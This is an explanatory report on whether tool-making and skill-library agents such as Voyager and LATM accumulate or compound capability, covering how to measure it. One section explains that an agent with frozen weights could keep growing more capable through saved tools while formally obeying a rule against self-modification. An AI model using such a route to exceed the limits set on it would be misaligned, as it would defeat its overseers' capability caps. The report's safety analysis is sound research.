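# Tool-Making and Skill-Library Agents as Evidence on How AI Capability Accumulates

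## What are tool-making agents, and what would it mean for their capability to compound?

A tool-making agent is an AI system that writes small programs or written instructions while it works, saves them, and reuses them on later tasks. Early examples built on language models date from 2023, including Voyager, which plays Minecraft and keeps the programs it writes there. The field has grown quickly since then. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on collections of such programs and instructions and closely related topics, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026.

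An agent, in this sense, is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again until it stops or runs out of steps. An ordinary program called a scaffold supplies the prompt, carries out the actions and keeps the records. The model is usually frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same while the agent works. On its own, such an agent learns nothing from one task to the next. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new. Anything the agent keeps for later tasks has to be stored outside the frozen model, in files that the scaffold loads again.

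This makes tool-making agents a useful test case. The model doesn't change over a run of tasks, so if an agent improves, the most likely reason is its saved tools.

### The loop these systems share

Suppose an agent is working on a map website and a user asks where a certain museum is. The agent finds the search box, types the museum's name, opens the best match and reads off the location. That takes perhaps eight steps, a few of them wrong turns. (The example adapts one from Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, who ran agents on a site like this.)

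A verifier then decides whether the attempt worked. Depending on the system, the verifier may be a test, a proof checker, the environment, or another model. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge each attempt with a yes or a no. If the verifier is too lenient, faulty routines enter the store and can mislead the agent for the rest of the run.

If the verdict is yes, the agent saves the steps that worked as a routine, replacing the museum's name with a placeholder so that the routine can be used for any place. This report calls the routine `find_place`.

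On a later task, the scaffold retrieves the saved item. It can put a small store into the prompt whole, but it has to choose which items to include from a larger one. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026), agents operate desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP. The model sees a catalogue of names and descriptions and requests the full text when an entry looks relevant.

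The agent can also build on what it has. When somebody asks for the museum's postcode, the new function only has to add the last part:

```
def get_postcode(name):
    place = find_place(name)
    return place.postcode
```

That function goes into the store as well, and one that prints an address label could call it in turn.

Papers use several words for the saved items. A tool here is code. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that runs outside the model, which the model uses by writing out the call and its inputs. A workflow is a saved routine in words that the agent reads and follows. Both items in the map example from *Agent Workflow Memory* are workflows. The agent first saved "Find a place by its name", and when a task asked for a zip code, it followed the same opening steps and then added new ones. "Skill" covers code, written routines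 and folders that hold both, and the skill library is the store that persists from task to task.

Jiang and colleagues define a skill more formally as having four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a rule for when to stop, and an interface for calling it. For `find_place`, the condition might be that the task includes a place name and the map site is open. The procedure is the search, which stops when a place page loads or the search returns no results. The postcode function calls `find_place` through its interface, which takes a name and returns a record of the place.

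Li treats the library as part of the agent's state and each change to it as a step of learning. That seems right for a frozen model, because the library and whatever else the scaffold remembers are the only parts of the agent that change over time.

### Cheaper, broader or faster-growing

An agent with a library can get better in three quite different ways, and it is easy to run them together.

Cost saving means that the agent solves the same tasks with fewer steps, fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) or fewer calls to an expensive model. With `find_place` in the library, the agent might answer the museum question in two steps instead of eight, but it could already answer the question without the tool.

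Accumulation means that the agent can solve more tasks as it saves more skills. For example, postcodes on the site might be behind a menu that the agent finds only one time in ten. Once it has saved the route to that menu, it can answer postcode questions that it used to fail.

Compounding is accumulation in which earlier skills make later ones easier to acquire. Suppose the agent worked out `get_postcode` in three attempts instead of ten because `find_place` already handled the searching. Substantial compounding needs many such links, with `get_postcode` in turn making the address label easier to learn. The economist Robin Hanson described the general idea in a 2008 post, "Fund UberTool?", which opens the collected Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second, and these relations can form loops.

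Wang and colleagues claim that capability compounds, describing a "snowball effect" in which the agent learns increasingly complex workflows. Their direct evidence is a case study of the place and zip code pair, in which one workflow builds on another only once.

The table below gives invented numbers for three agents. Each agent works through ten tasks with the same compute budget per task. After every task, it takes the same 100-problem exam and may not save anything from it. With an empty library, each agent would solve 40 of the problems, taking 20 steps for each.

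| After task | Cost saving: steps per solved problem (40 solved throughout) | Accumulation: problems solved (20 steps each) | Compounding: problems solved (20 steps each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 42 | 41 |
| 2 | 18 | 44 | 42 |
| 3 | 16 | 46 | 44 |
| 4 | 15 | 48 | 46 |
| 5 | 14 | 50 | 49 |
| 6 | 13 | 52 | 52 |
| 7 | 12 | 54 | 56 |
| 8 | 11 | 56 | 61 |
| 9 | 11 | 58 | 67 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 74 |

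The accumulating agent becomes able to solve two more problems with every task. The compounding agent gains one per task at first and seven by the end, but halfway through it is still behind, so an experiment that stopped there would miss the difference. This is a practical worry because *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for learning from experience, uses sequences of tens of problems, partly to limit cost.

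Real data would be messier than this. A curve can speed up without any compounding. For example, a skill for logging in might let an agent solve thirty more exam problems at once without making any other skill easier to learn. And because an exam of 100 problems has a maximum score, an agent whose skills did compound would level off near the top and appear to have stopped learning.

### Why AI safety researchers ask

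Some proposals for safe AI depend on the answer. In the 2010s the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described, on the wiki Arbital, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out orders of limited scope. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own and would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A limited task needs only limited power, so designers could in principle cap the system's power at what the task needs. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) makes this limit a requirement. An AI ordered to paint all cars pink should not want to improve itself beyond what the painting needs, and should ask the user before trying to develop new technology.

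Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a stricter design that runs on algorithms people understand and does no extensive self-modification. In it, Yudkowsky accepts that this design gives up whatever capability self-improvement might bring. He also points to a gap in the restriction, since people can't rewrite their own brains but changed how they do arithmetic by building calculators. An agent with frozen weights that writes `find_place` does something similar. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, objected in the comments that "self-modification" is not meaningfully distinct from AI systems doing AI design.

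A rule against changing an agent's weights leaves out little that matters if the agent's tools only save steps. But if the gains from those tools compound, the agent could keep growing more capable without breaking the rule.

### Four checks on the evidence

A higher score for the agent with a library could reflect any, all or none of the three kinds of improvement. Four checks help narrow down the explanation.

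A **learning curve** plots success, or cost, against the number of tasks completed. It can show when an improvement came and whether it lasted. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, success on the map site climbed over roughly the first 40 tasks and then levelled off. The curve can't show what caused an improvement, because later tasks may just be easier. Asawa and colleagues point out that a rising curve is a reliable sign of learning only when difficulty stays even. They average over several runs, which can present the problems in different orders. A flat stretch is also ambiguous, since the agent may have stopped learning or there may have been nothing more to learn from the website.

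To get a **reuse count**, a researcher searches the agent's solutions for each saved skill and counts the solutions it appears in after the first. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) explains that accuracy is no substitute, because a strong model can ignore a useless library and solve the problems itself, while a weak model can fail even with an excellent library. The paper studies systems for mathematics, where the saved items include lemmas, small proved statements that can be used in larger proofs. A lemma that appears in two solutions counts as reused once.

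A text search easily finds direct reuse, where the skill appears unchanged, but soft reuse, where the model uses the skill as an example to adapt, is much harder to spot. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, measured soft reuse by the share of a lemma's words that one would have to delete or replace to fit the lemma inside the new proof. They then compared lemmas the model had received with similar ones it had not, because proofs on related topics share a lot of wording anyway.

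A reuse count near zero is strong evidence that the library did not produce a gain, provided the count includes soft reuse. A high count is weaker evidence that the library did produce it. Hu and colleagues note that their logs show which skills the agent fetched, but not what effect those skills had.

A **compute-matched baseline** is a system without a tool library that gets the same amount of computation as the system with one. A fair comparison needs this baseline because writing and testing tools takes computation, and language models often do better simply because they get more tries. For example, TroVE builds a toolbox of Python functions as it works through mathematics problems, and it generates 15 candidate answers to each. Its developers reported 22% correct, against 12% for the same model without a toolbox. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) found that the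 model without a toolbox reached 24% when it also got 15 tries.

Matching compute is difficult, partly because it requires a common unit. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had to use price as a stand-in for processor time. A library also takes the most compute at the start and may help only later, so a short comparison can be unfair to it. The researchers saw this problem in their experiment and extended the baseline runs to address it. Even if the library did better with equal compute, that result alone wouldn't show how it helped.

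**Reset test.** Experimenters run the same agent on the same tasks under two conditions. In one the library persists, and in the other they empty it before each task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) writes the benefit at task *t* as

ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t),

where P is performance. Asawa and colleagues use the same difference under the name "gain". Whatever makes task *t* hard affects both terms, which removes the main weakness of the learning curve.

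*ProofEvolve* (2026), a system that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean, solved 19.8% of its targets with a growing library and 7.3% with a library that started empty each time. However, the targets were synthetic, and the researchers had built each later one out of lemmas that earlier ones establish. The experiment therefore shows that reusing earlier results helps when later problems build on them, but not how often ordinary work is like that.

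Chance can also look like a benefit. In a comparison similar to the reset test, Hu and colleagues tested a growing library against one that stayed empty throughout. Both libraries were empty by design for the first five rounds, but the two conditions still differed by 9.1 percentage points during those rounds in the word processor LibreOffice Writer. The later gap was 11.8 points, with only one run per condition, so the skills may account for little of it.

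Even a solid gain can have more than one explanation. If the experimenters kept both the conversation history and the library, the gain might come from the history. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore recommends also comparing the agent with one that has the full history in its prompt. The gain might also reflect only greater efficiency. In one of the tests from Asawa and colleagues, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earns more reward the fewer queries it makes, so a positive gain could mean only that it reached the same answers with fewer queries.

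To detect compounding, the experimenter would have to remove a specific earlier skill rather than the whole library. In the map example, that means deleting `find_place`, asking the agent to learn `get_postcode` without it, and counting how many more attempts the agent needs. If it needs no more than before, `find_place` did not make `get_postcode` easier to learn, even though the saved code for `get_postcode` calls it.

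## What did the Minecraft agent Voyager show?

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a Minecraft agent on OpenAI's GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. The agent saved its skills as programs, and the researchers wrote that composing new skills from old ones rapidly "compounds" its abilities. Their experiments suggest that the saved programs help, but most of Voyager's success came from other parts of the system, and nobody measured the compounding directly.

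In Minecraft, players mine the blocks that make up the world and turn them into equipment. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and only an iron pickaxe or better can mine diamonds. Players call this progression the technology tree. It makes the game a natural place to look for compounding, because later goals depend on earlier ones.

### From a task to a saved skill

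Voyager starts by choosing its own task. GPT-4 receives a description of what the agent carries, which blocks and creatures are nearby, and which tasks the agent has completed or failed. It also receives an instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible without picking anything too hard yet. It replies with a single task, such as crafting a stone shovel. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.

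Voyager uses a second prompt to have GPT-4 write a JavaScript function that does the task. The function controls the character through Mineflayer, a programming interface for Minecraft. The prompt includes skills from the library and functions that the developers wrote for common actions like mining a block, crafting an item or smelting ore.

The scaffold then runs the code and returns any error messages and game messages to GPT-4. If a game message shows that the shovel needs two more sticks, the next version of the program can make the sticks first. GPT-4 gets up to four rounds to produce working code. After each round, another instance of GPT-4, the verifier, checks the agent's current state against the task and, if the task isn't done, suggests what to fix. After four failures, the curriculum moves to another task, though it may return to the failed one later.

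When the verifier approves the program, the scaffold adds it to the skill library. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a short description of the program, and the scaffold stores the program under an embedding of that description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it, and the scaffold uses that suggestion and the latest feedback to find the five skills with the closest descriptions. In a test of 309 retrievals, the relevant skill was among the five 96.5% of the time.

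New skills can call old ones. Wang and colleagues printed five saved skills, and three of them do so: smelting iron calls a skill for making a furnace, fishing calls one for making a fishing rod, and making planks calls one for mining a log. The plank skill looks roughly like this, simplified from the JavaScript:

```
def craft_planks():
    log = find_log_in_inventory()
    if log is None:
        mine_wood_log()        # a skill saved earlier
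    craft(planks_from(log))
```

The printed code has a bug in the branch that calls the older skill. If the agent has no log, it mines one, but `log` still holds nothing, so the last line fails. The verifier could easily miss this because it judges the state of the game after a run, and if the agent already had a log, the faulty branch never ran. A program in Voyager's library is therefore known to have worked only once, in one situation. Some later robot systems are stricter. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a system called ASPIRE adds a repair to its shared library only after a fresh verifier agent has reproduced the success.

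### What the headline numbers compare

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times for 160 prompting iterations each, where an iteration is one round of writing and running code. Voyager found 63, 58 and 67 different items, which gives the published average of 63. AutoGPT, the best of three rival agents, averaged about 19, hence the claim that Voyager finds 3.3 times as many items. The other two, ReAct and Reflexion, never found more than five in a run.

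All three rivals came from work on text tasks, and the researchers adapted them to Minecraft. None had an automatic curriculum. Their only instruction was to explore and get as many items as possible. AutoGPT also had no verifier and no skill library. So the factor of 3.3 compares whole systems, and it can't show which part was responsible. (An item count is also a crude measure, since dirt counts for as much as a diamond sword.)

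The researchers removed Voyager's parts one at a time to see which mattered. When they replaced the automatic curriculum with a random one, the number of items the agent found fell by 93%, to perhaps four or five. With a random curriculum, the agent may have to make diamond equipment before it has a pickaxe. The agent found about 11 items when GPT-3.5 wrote the code, and using GPT-4 instead led to 5.7 times as many.

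Removing self-verification cut the number of items Voyager discovered by 73%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites this as a sign that the acceptance test affects what an agent learns to reuse. That may be true, but some of the drop probably came from wasted rounds. Without a verifier, the agent couldn't detect when it had finished a task, so it spent all four rounds on every task, including those it had solved in the first.

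Wang and colleagues gave no percentage for the skill library. They plotted the item count over time and noted that the version without a library tends to level off late in the run.

### What the library added

Two other experiments did measure the library's effect. In the first, the researchers counted how many iterations the agent took to reach each level of the technology tree. In the second, they emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world, and gave it four tasks it had not seen, with a limit of 50 iterations each. The table shows average iterations, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

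| Goal | With library | Without library | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 7 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 1.2 |
| Stone tool | 11 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 9 ± 4 (3 of 3) | 0.8 |
| Iron tool | 21 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 29 ± 11 (3 of 3) | 1.4 |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1 of 3) | never (0 of 3) | – |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 ± 3 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 1.9 |
| New world: golden sword | 18 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 30 ± 9 (3 of 3) | 1.7 |
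| New world: lava bucket | 21 ± 5 (3 of 3) | 27 ± 9 (3 of 3) | 1.3 |
| New world: compass | 18 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 26 ± 3 (3 of 3) | 1.4 |

The technology tree results are weak evidence that the skill library helps. The library made no clear difference to wooden or stone tools, as one would expect when it is still nearly empty. The gain on iron tools is smaller than the spread between runs without the library. The diamond result is weak evidence of a new ability because it rests on a single run. If one of the six runs was going to find diamonds by luck, there was an even chance that it would be one of the three with the library.

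The new-world tasks are better evidence. The library helped on all four, and on the compass the gap was clearly larger than the variation between runs. But the library mostly saved effort, since the agent without it still succeeded in 11 of 12 runs. The one extra success with the library, on the diamond pickaxe, is the only evidence from this test that Voyager itself accumulated capability.

Building the library also took iterations. Across the four tasks, the library saved 43 iterations, or about 11 per task. If building it took one exploration run of 160 iterations, the agent would have to do about 15 such tasks before the library saved as many iterations as it took to build.

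The library accounts for roughly 7% of Voyager's improvement over AutoGPT in making iron tools. AutoGPT took 135 iterations to make one, Voyager without its library took 29, and the full system took 21, so the library saved 8 of the 114 iterations between AutoGPT and the full system. On the new-world tasks, AutoGPT failed all 12 runs, Voyager without the library succeeded in 11, and the full system succeeded in all 12. The library's share is only a rough estimate because Voyager's parts depend on each other, which is why the drops of 93% and 73% in the ablations add up to more than 100%.

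These shares are too low if the library matters mainly late in a long run, as the levelling-off suggests. Even so, they make it unlikely that the library was the main source of Voyager's performance. Most of that performance came from the curriculum, the verifier and, above all, GPT-4's ability to write code.

### Do the skills compound?

A skill library should matter more as tasks get longer, because GPT-4 has more chances to make a mistake in a longer program. As an invented example, suppose a program has ten parts and GPT-4 gets each one right 90% of the time. It would write the whole program correctly in about 35% of attempts. If the library already covered seven of the parts, GPT-4 would only have to write the other three, and it would get all three right about 73% of the time. The longer programs that the library makes feasible should in turn become material for even longer ones.

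Some of Voyager's results fit this account. The agent without a library levelled off, while the full system kept finding items. In the new world, the library saved the least work on the lava bucket, which needs some iron but no iron pickaxe, and the most on the diamond pickaxe, which takes the longest series of steps of the four tasks. The skills also helped a different agent, AutoGPT. When Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's library, its successes in 12 runs rose from none to four, so the library gave at least that agent new abilities.

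These results don't distinguish compounding from plain accumulation. A longer task contains more steps that the library already covers, so the library would save more iterations even if no skill had made another easier to learn. AutoGPT's use of finished skills shows that they are useful, but not that they help an agent learn new ones.

Another problem with the exploration curve is that Voyager accumulates equipment as well as skills. An agent with an iron pickaxe can reach more of the game than one without, regardless of what is in its skill library. The researchers also let the character keep its belongings when it died. Some of the progress that looks like skills building on skills therefore comes from in-game tools giving access to more items. The new-world test removes this effect by emptying the inventory, and in that test the agent had nearly as many successes without the library as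 with it.

GPT-4's training data also included information about Minecraft. *Lomekwi* (2026) gives the example that zombies drop rotten flesh, which a new player has to discover but GPT-4 had already encountered in training. Even Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, could reproduce much of the technology tree. In tests reported in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), it named the right ingredients for 81% of 37 items connected with tools. Much of Voyager's apparent discovery was GPT-4 turning information from its training into working code.

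In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) tested how far Voyager depends on this knowledge by changing the game's crafting recipes. In the normal game, their copy of Voyager, running on GPT-4-turbo, made wooden tools in 8 steps on average and iron tools in 27. With the new recipes, wooden tools took 95 steps, and it never made an iron tool in three runs of 200 steps. The test was harsher than necessary because Voyager's error messages could still describe the old recipes, so the agent may have been following wrong advice. Even so, the skill library helped little, because it can only store what the agent has done at least once, and the agent did very little successfully under the new recipes.

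The developers also did much of the difficult work for Voyager. It never had to learn to walk around a hill or swing a pickaxe, because one call to a ready-made function finds a path to a block and collects it. Voyager also reads data that human players don't see, such as the names of all nearby blocks. When Yu and Lu removed that data, Voyager never found a river, though it had found one in two of three runs before.

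The technology tree is also finite, with only four levels of tools in this experiment, and that limit hides any compounding. Wang and colleagues could have looked for compounding in the library itself by counting how often skills were reused or how many layers deep the calls go, but they published neither count. Retrieval accuracy is no replacement, because GPT-4 may ignore a skill in its prompt. The three printed skills that call others are evidence of one layer, and in one of them the call leads directly to a bug.

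### Reruns with newer models

At least two groups besides Yu and Lu have since rerun Voyager. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) ran it with GPT-4o, and *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) ran it six times each with GPT-5-mini and the open model Qwen3-Coder-Next. The table again gives average iterations and successful runs.

| Model | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond level |
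|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8 (3 of 3) | 10 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 113 (2 of 3) |
| GPT-4o | 11 (3 of 3) | 19 (3 of 3) | 25 (2 of 3) | not tried |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 (6 of 6) | 13 (6 of 6) | 34 (6 of 6) | 99 (2 of 6) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9 (6 of 6) | 24 (6 of 6) | 60 (4 of 6) | 94 (1 of 6) |

The conditions differ somewhat, since Yu and Lu counted obtaining a diamond rather than making a diamond tool, and Smyth and Suglia stopped after 30 iterations. Still, the broad result held up. Voyager gets to iron fairly reliably and to diamonds about a third of the time. All of these runs kept the library, so they confirm how well Voyager performs but not how much the library contributes.

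Newer models did no better, which is a little surprising. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the prompts suit GPT-4 in particular. Another possibility, supported by Shi and colleagues' work, is that something in Voyager's design limits it at the diamond level.

### What the successors changed

Voyager never revises a skill after saving it, but Shi and colleagues built a system that does. When a task fails, the system traces which skills the program called, finds the one at fault, and repairs it. It changes skills with a good record less often. It also merges duplicate skills and moves shared steps into separate skills, and it undoes such a change if success on recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

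This version made diamond tools in all 12 of its runs, six with each model, while Voyager made them in three of 12 with the same models. With GPT-5-mini it needed 35 iterations on average. Without the repair step, it still reached iron at about the usual speed but didn't make a diamond tool in any of its three runs. With so few runs the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast is much sharper than anything in the original library ablation. It suggests that saving skills helps an agent less when some of them are faulty, because a long program fails if any skill it relies on fails.

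Shi and colleagues also reported a reuse ratio for their network of skills, about 0.4 with GPT-5-mini and 0.15 with Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose skills formed a flatter structure. The agent with the flatter network still made diamond tools every time, in 49 iterations on average. At least in Minecraft, an agent can apparently reach the top of the tech tree without reusing skills much.

*Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave its agent a finished library of 40 basic skills and 183 composite ones, some carried over from Voyager, rather than having it learn them. The composite skills check their own prerequisites, so the skill for mining diamonds calls the one for making an iron pickaxe if the agent doesn't have that pickaxe. The agent obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 runs, and within fifteen minutes in all of them. So an agent with a nested library can obtain diamonds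 reliably, but the result doesn't show how fast an agent could build an equally good library by itself, because people built this one.

Smyth and Suglia instead widened the range of tasks to include building, which Voyager's curriculum avoids because its verifier can't see the result. They gave the agent screenshots, and it built an average of 2.75 different structures per run of 50 iterations, mostly simple ones such as poles and walls. In a separate set of 50 building tests, the verifier reported 20 successes, and a manual check confirmed 18 of them. Both false reports were among the four successes reported for pyramids.

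*MineEvolve* (2026) saves lessons from failure as well as success. For example, if the agent keeps moving around near a block without collecting it, the system stores a "remedy", which is an instruction to clear the way or try another route. The agent's job is also harder than Voyager's, because a separate model controls the character's movements from the screen image, without Voyager's ready-made functions. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, it succeeded in 55% of attempts across 70 tasks, compared with 52% for the best earlier system. On the harder tasks, which involve iron, diamonds, armour and the game's circuitry, it still failed about 60% of the time. Many failures in such tasks come from blocked paths and missing tools rather than from misunderstanding the goal.

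## What is gained when a tool is made once and used many times?

Voyager would have needed about 15 more tasks to save as many iterations as it spent building its library. Every saved tool takes work up front, and the later savings are easiest to measure when the same type of task recurs. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents LATM, a system for such tasks in which an expensive model makes a tool once and a cheap model reuses it. The tools save a lot of money and make the cheap model about as accurate as the expensive one. But they never help LATM make other tools, so the gains don't compound.

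### How LATM makes and uses a tool

LATM makes a separate tool for each type of task. One of the six types in the experiments, Dyck language, gives the model a string of brackets and asks for the missing closing brackets. GPT-4, the tool maker, sees three solved examples and writes a general Python function for them. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again. Here is a simplified version of its function:

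```
def complete_sequence(brackets):
    closing = {"(": ")", "[": "]", "<": ">", "{": "}"}
    still_open = []
    for b in brackets:
        if b in closing:
            still_open.append(b)
        else:
            still_open.pop()
    return "".join(closing[b] for b in reversed(still_open))
```

GPT-4 then writes tests based on three more solved examples. Each test turns a question into a function call and compares the result with the known answer. If a test fails, GPT-4 may correct the call but not the function, so this step can reject a bad function but can't repair it. Error messages led to a successful correction in only 2 of 60 trials. In the last step, GPT-4 packages the tests with the function as examples of how to call it.

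From then on, GPT-3.5 handles the questions. It reads the package and writes a call such as `complete_sequence("([{}")`. Python returns the answer, `])`, so GPT-3.5 never has to keep track of the brackets itself.

When different types of task arrive mixed together, a third model, the dispatcher, compares each request with a list of existing tools. It either passes the request on with the matching tool or reports that none fits, in which case a strong model or a person answers the request and LATM stores it until there are enough examples to make a new tool. GPT-3.5, used as the dispatcher, picked the right tool 95% of the time and correctly judged whether a request needed a new one 96% of the time. But the test used only six types of task, which are easy to tell apart, and ordinary requests would be harder to sort.

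### What the tools did for each model

Cai and colleagues tested the tools on 240 new questions per task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Without a tool, the models reasoned step by step in words on the first four tasks and answered directly on the last two.

| Task | What the function does | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tool | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
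| Logical deduction | Tries every order of five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Carries out each swap in turn | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Dyck language | Keeps track of open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
| Word sorting | Sorts a list | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Chinese remainder theorem | Tries every number up to a limit | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
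| Meeting scheduling | Finds overlapping free time | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 100.0 |
| Average | | 37.8 | 95.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 |

The tools narrowed the average gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 29 points to less than one. With a tool available, the model only has to turn the question into a call, and GPT-3.5 does that about as well as GPT-4 on most of the tasks.

Logical deduction is the exception, probably because the call has to express every clue in code (for example, that the gray book is to the right of the orange one). GPT-4's drop on this task, from 88.8% to 86.6%, amounts to only about five questions out of 240 and could be due to chance. On Dyck language, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 with the same tool because it sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the string to the function.

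Making the tools is much harder than using them. In five attempts per task, GPT-3.5 made no working tool for logical deduction, shuffled objects or meeting scheduling, mainly because its functions were not general enough. GPT-4 succeeded three times on logical deduction, four on shuffled objects and three on meeting scheduling. Both models succeeded every time on the other three tasks. So on the three harder tasks, GPT-3.5's improvement came from GPT-4's ability to write the function.

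A model also has to be good enough to use the tools. Davinci, an older OpenAI model, got only 12% on logical deduction and 16% on Dyck language with the tools that GPT-4 made.

GPT-4 also improved, from 66.5% to 95.5% on average. It could already write these functions, so the gain doesn't show that its ability grew. The experiment compares running code with answering in words. It didn't include a version of GPT-4 that wrote a new program for every question, which might have done just as well using more compute.

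*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much of the improvement comes from code alone. Its system makes a new tool for each problem, decides in a separate step how to call it, and repairs code that crashes. On competition mathematics problems, ChatGPT got 37.9% right when it reasoned in words, 53.9% when it wrote an ordinary program and could fix errors, and 59.7% with CREATOR. Writing and fixing ordinary programs therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the improvement, and none of it came from reusing tools.

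Qian and colleagues tested reuse separately, on 100 groups of three problems that share a method, such as calculating a profit. ChatGPT got 63.0% right when it made a tool for each problem, and 78.3% when it could apply a correct tool from one problem to the other two. Reuse helped in 39 groups and hurt in two. The result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers passed on tools they knew were correct. An agent without an answer key would sometimes pass on a faulty one.

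### When does a tool pay for itself?

At the time of the LATM experiments, a call to GPT-4 cost over 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5. Suppose a cheap call costs 1, a strong call costs 15, and making a tool takes ten strong calls, or 150. Answering *n* questions then costs

- 15*n* with the strong model alone
- 150 + *n* with the tool and the cheap model.

The two totals are equal when 14*n* = 150, which gives *n* ≈ 10.7, so the total is lower with the tool from the eleventh use onward. After 100 uses, it is 250 instead of 1,500. Each use still takes one call, which adds 1 to the total instead of 15, so the total with the tool can never fall below a fifteenth of the total without it.

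More generally, if making the tool takes *M* strong calls and a strong call costs *r* times as much as a cheap one, the break-even point is *M* × *r*/(*r* − 1) uses. Unless the two prices are similar, the fraction is close to 1, and a wider price gap barely lowers the break-even point. Even if the strong model cost 100 times as much, the tool would still need 11 uses to recover its cost.

Failed attempts matter more. GPT-4 made a working logical deduction tool in three of five attempts. At ten calls per attempt, it would need about 17 calls on average to make one that works, which would raise the break-even point to 18 uses. The calculation also assumes that the cheaper model's answers are as good as GPT-4's, but on logical deduction, GPT-3.5 with the tool scored nine points below GPT-4 alone.

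Building the tools takes more work when the tasks are more varied. In *CRAFT*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 solve a range of training problems, rewrite the correct solutions as general functions, check those functions and remove duplicates. A model facing a new problem then searches this collection for functions that might help. In one example, the task is to find the smallest number in a table with an empty row. The function CREATOR wrote on the spot crashed on that row, while CRAFT found a saved one that could handle it.

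Building the CRAFT collections cost around $2,500. In their survey of tools, Wang and colleagues divided the tokens used to make tools among the test questions. Tool-making accounted for about half of CRAFT's tokens on mathematics, but under 1% of the tokens in LATM, which used each tool for 240 questions of the same kind.

### Why LATM's gains can't compound

LATM has one function for each type of task, and no function calls another. The tool maker's prompt specifies a function that uses only standard Python libraries, which excludes earlier tools. The dispatcher receives the list of existing tools, but the tool maker does not. The tool maker therefore writes every new tool from scratch, and earlier tools don't make later ones easier to make.

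Suppose LATM only has a function for scheduling meetings between two people, and users start asking for meetings between three. A compounding system would build the new function from the old one and so need fewer attempts. LATM would collect new examples and write a separate function. At best this is accumulation, in which each tool lets the cheap model handle one more type of task.

The tasks wouldn't reveal compounding either, because all the examples in a LATM task need the same single tool, as Wang and colleagues point out. Cai and colleagues write that models making their own tools could "grow and achieve unprecedented capabilities automatically". They don't test this in their experiments, and they leave upgrading existing tools to future work.

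### Replaying whole runs

Several systems from 2026 apply the same idea to agents that operate computers and phones. They turn the agent's first successful run into a program that repeats it later with few or no calls to a model. In *PreAct* (2026), the program checks the screen while running and returns control to the full agent if something is unexpected. A successful replay is 8.5 to 13 times faster than an ordinary run.

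*SkillDroid* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent on an Android phone reuse tasks it has already done. When the agent sets an alarm for 7:30, SkillDroid saves the sequence of taps and turns the time into a blank that later requests can fill in. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 150 requests covering 15 types of task, including casual wordings such as "Wake me up at 6 tomorrow". SkillDroid completed 85.3% of the requests with an average of 5.8 model calls each, while the same agent without saved skills completed 62.0% with an average of 11.3. The time per request fell less, from 84 seconds to 69.

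Chen and colleagues also report that all 79 replays succeeded, but that count excludes replays that broke down. SkillDroid attempted 108 replays, and in the other 29 it had to fall back on the full agent, which completed 22 of them. These requests took 113 seconds on average, about half a minute longer than starting fresh.

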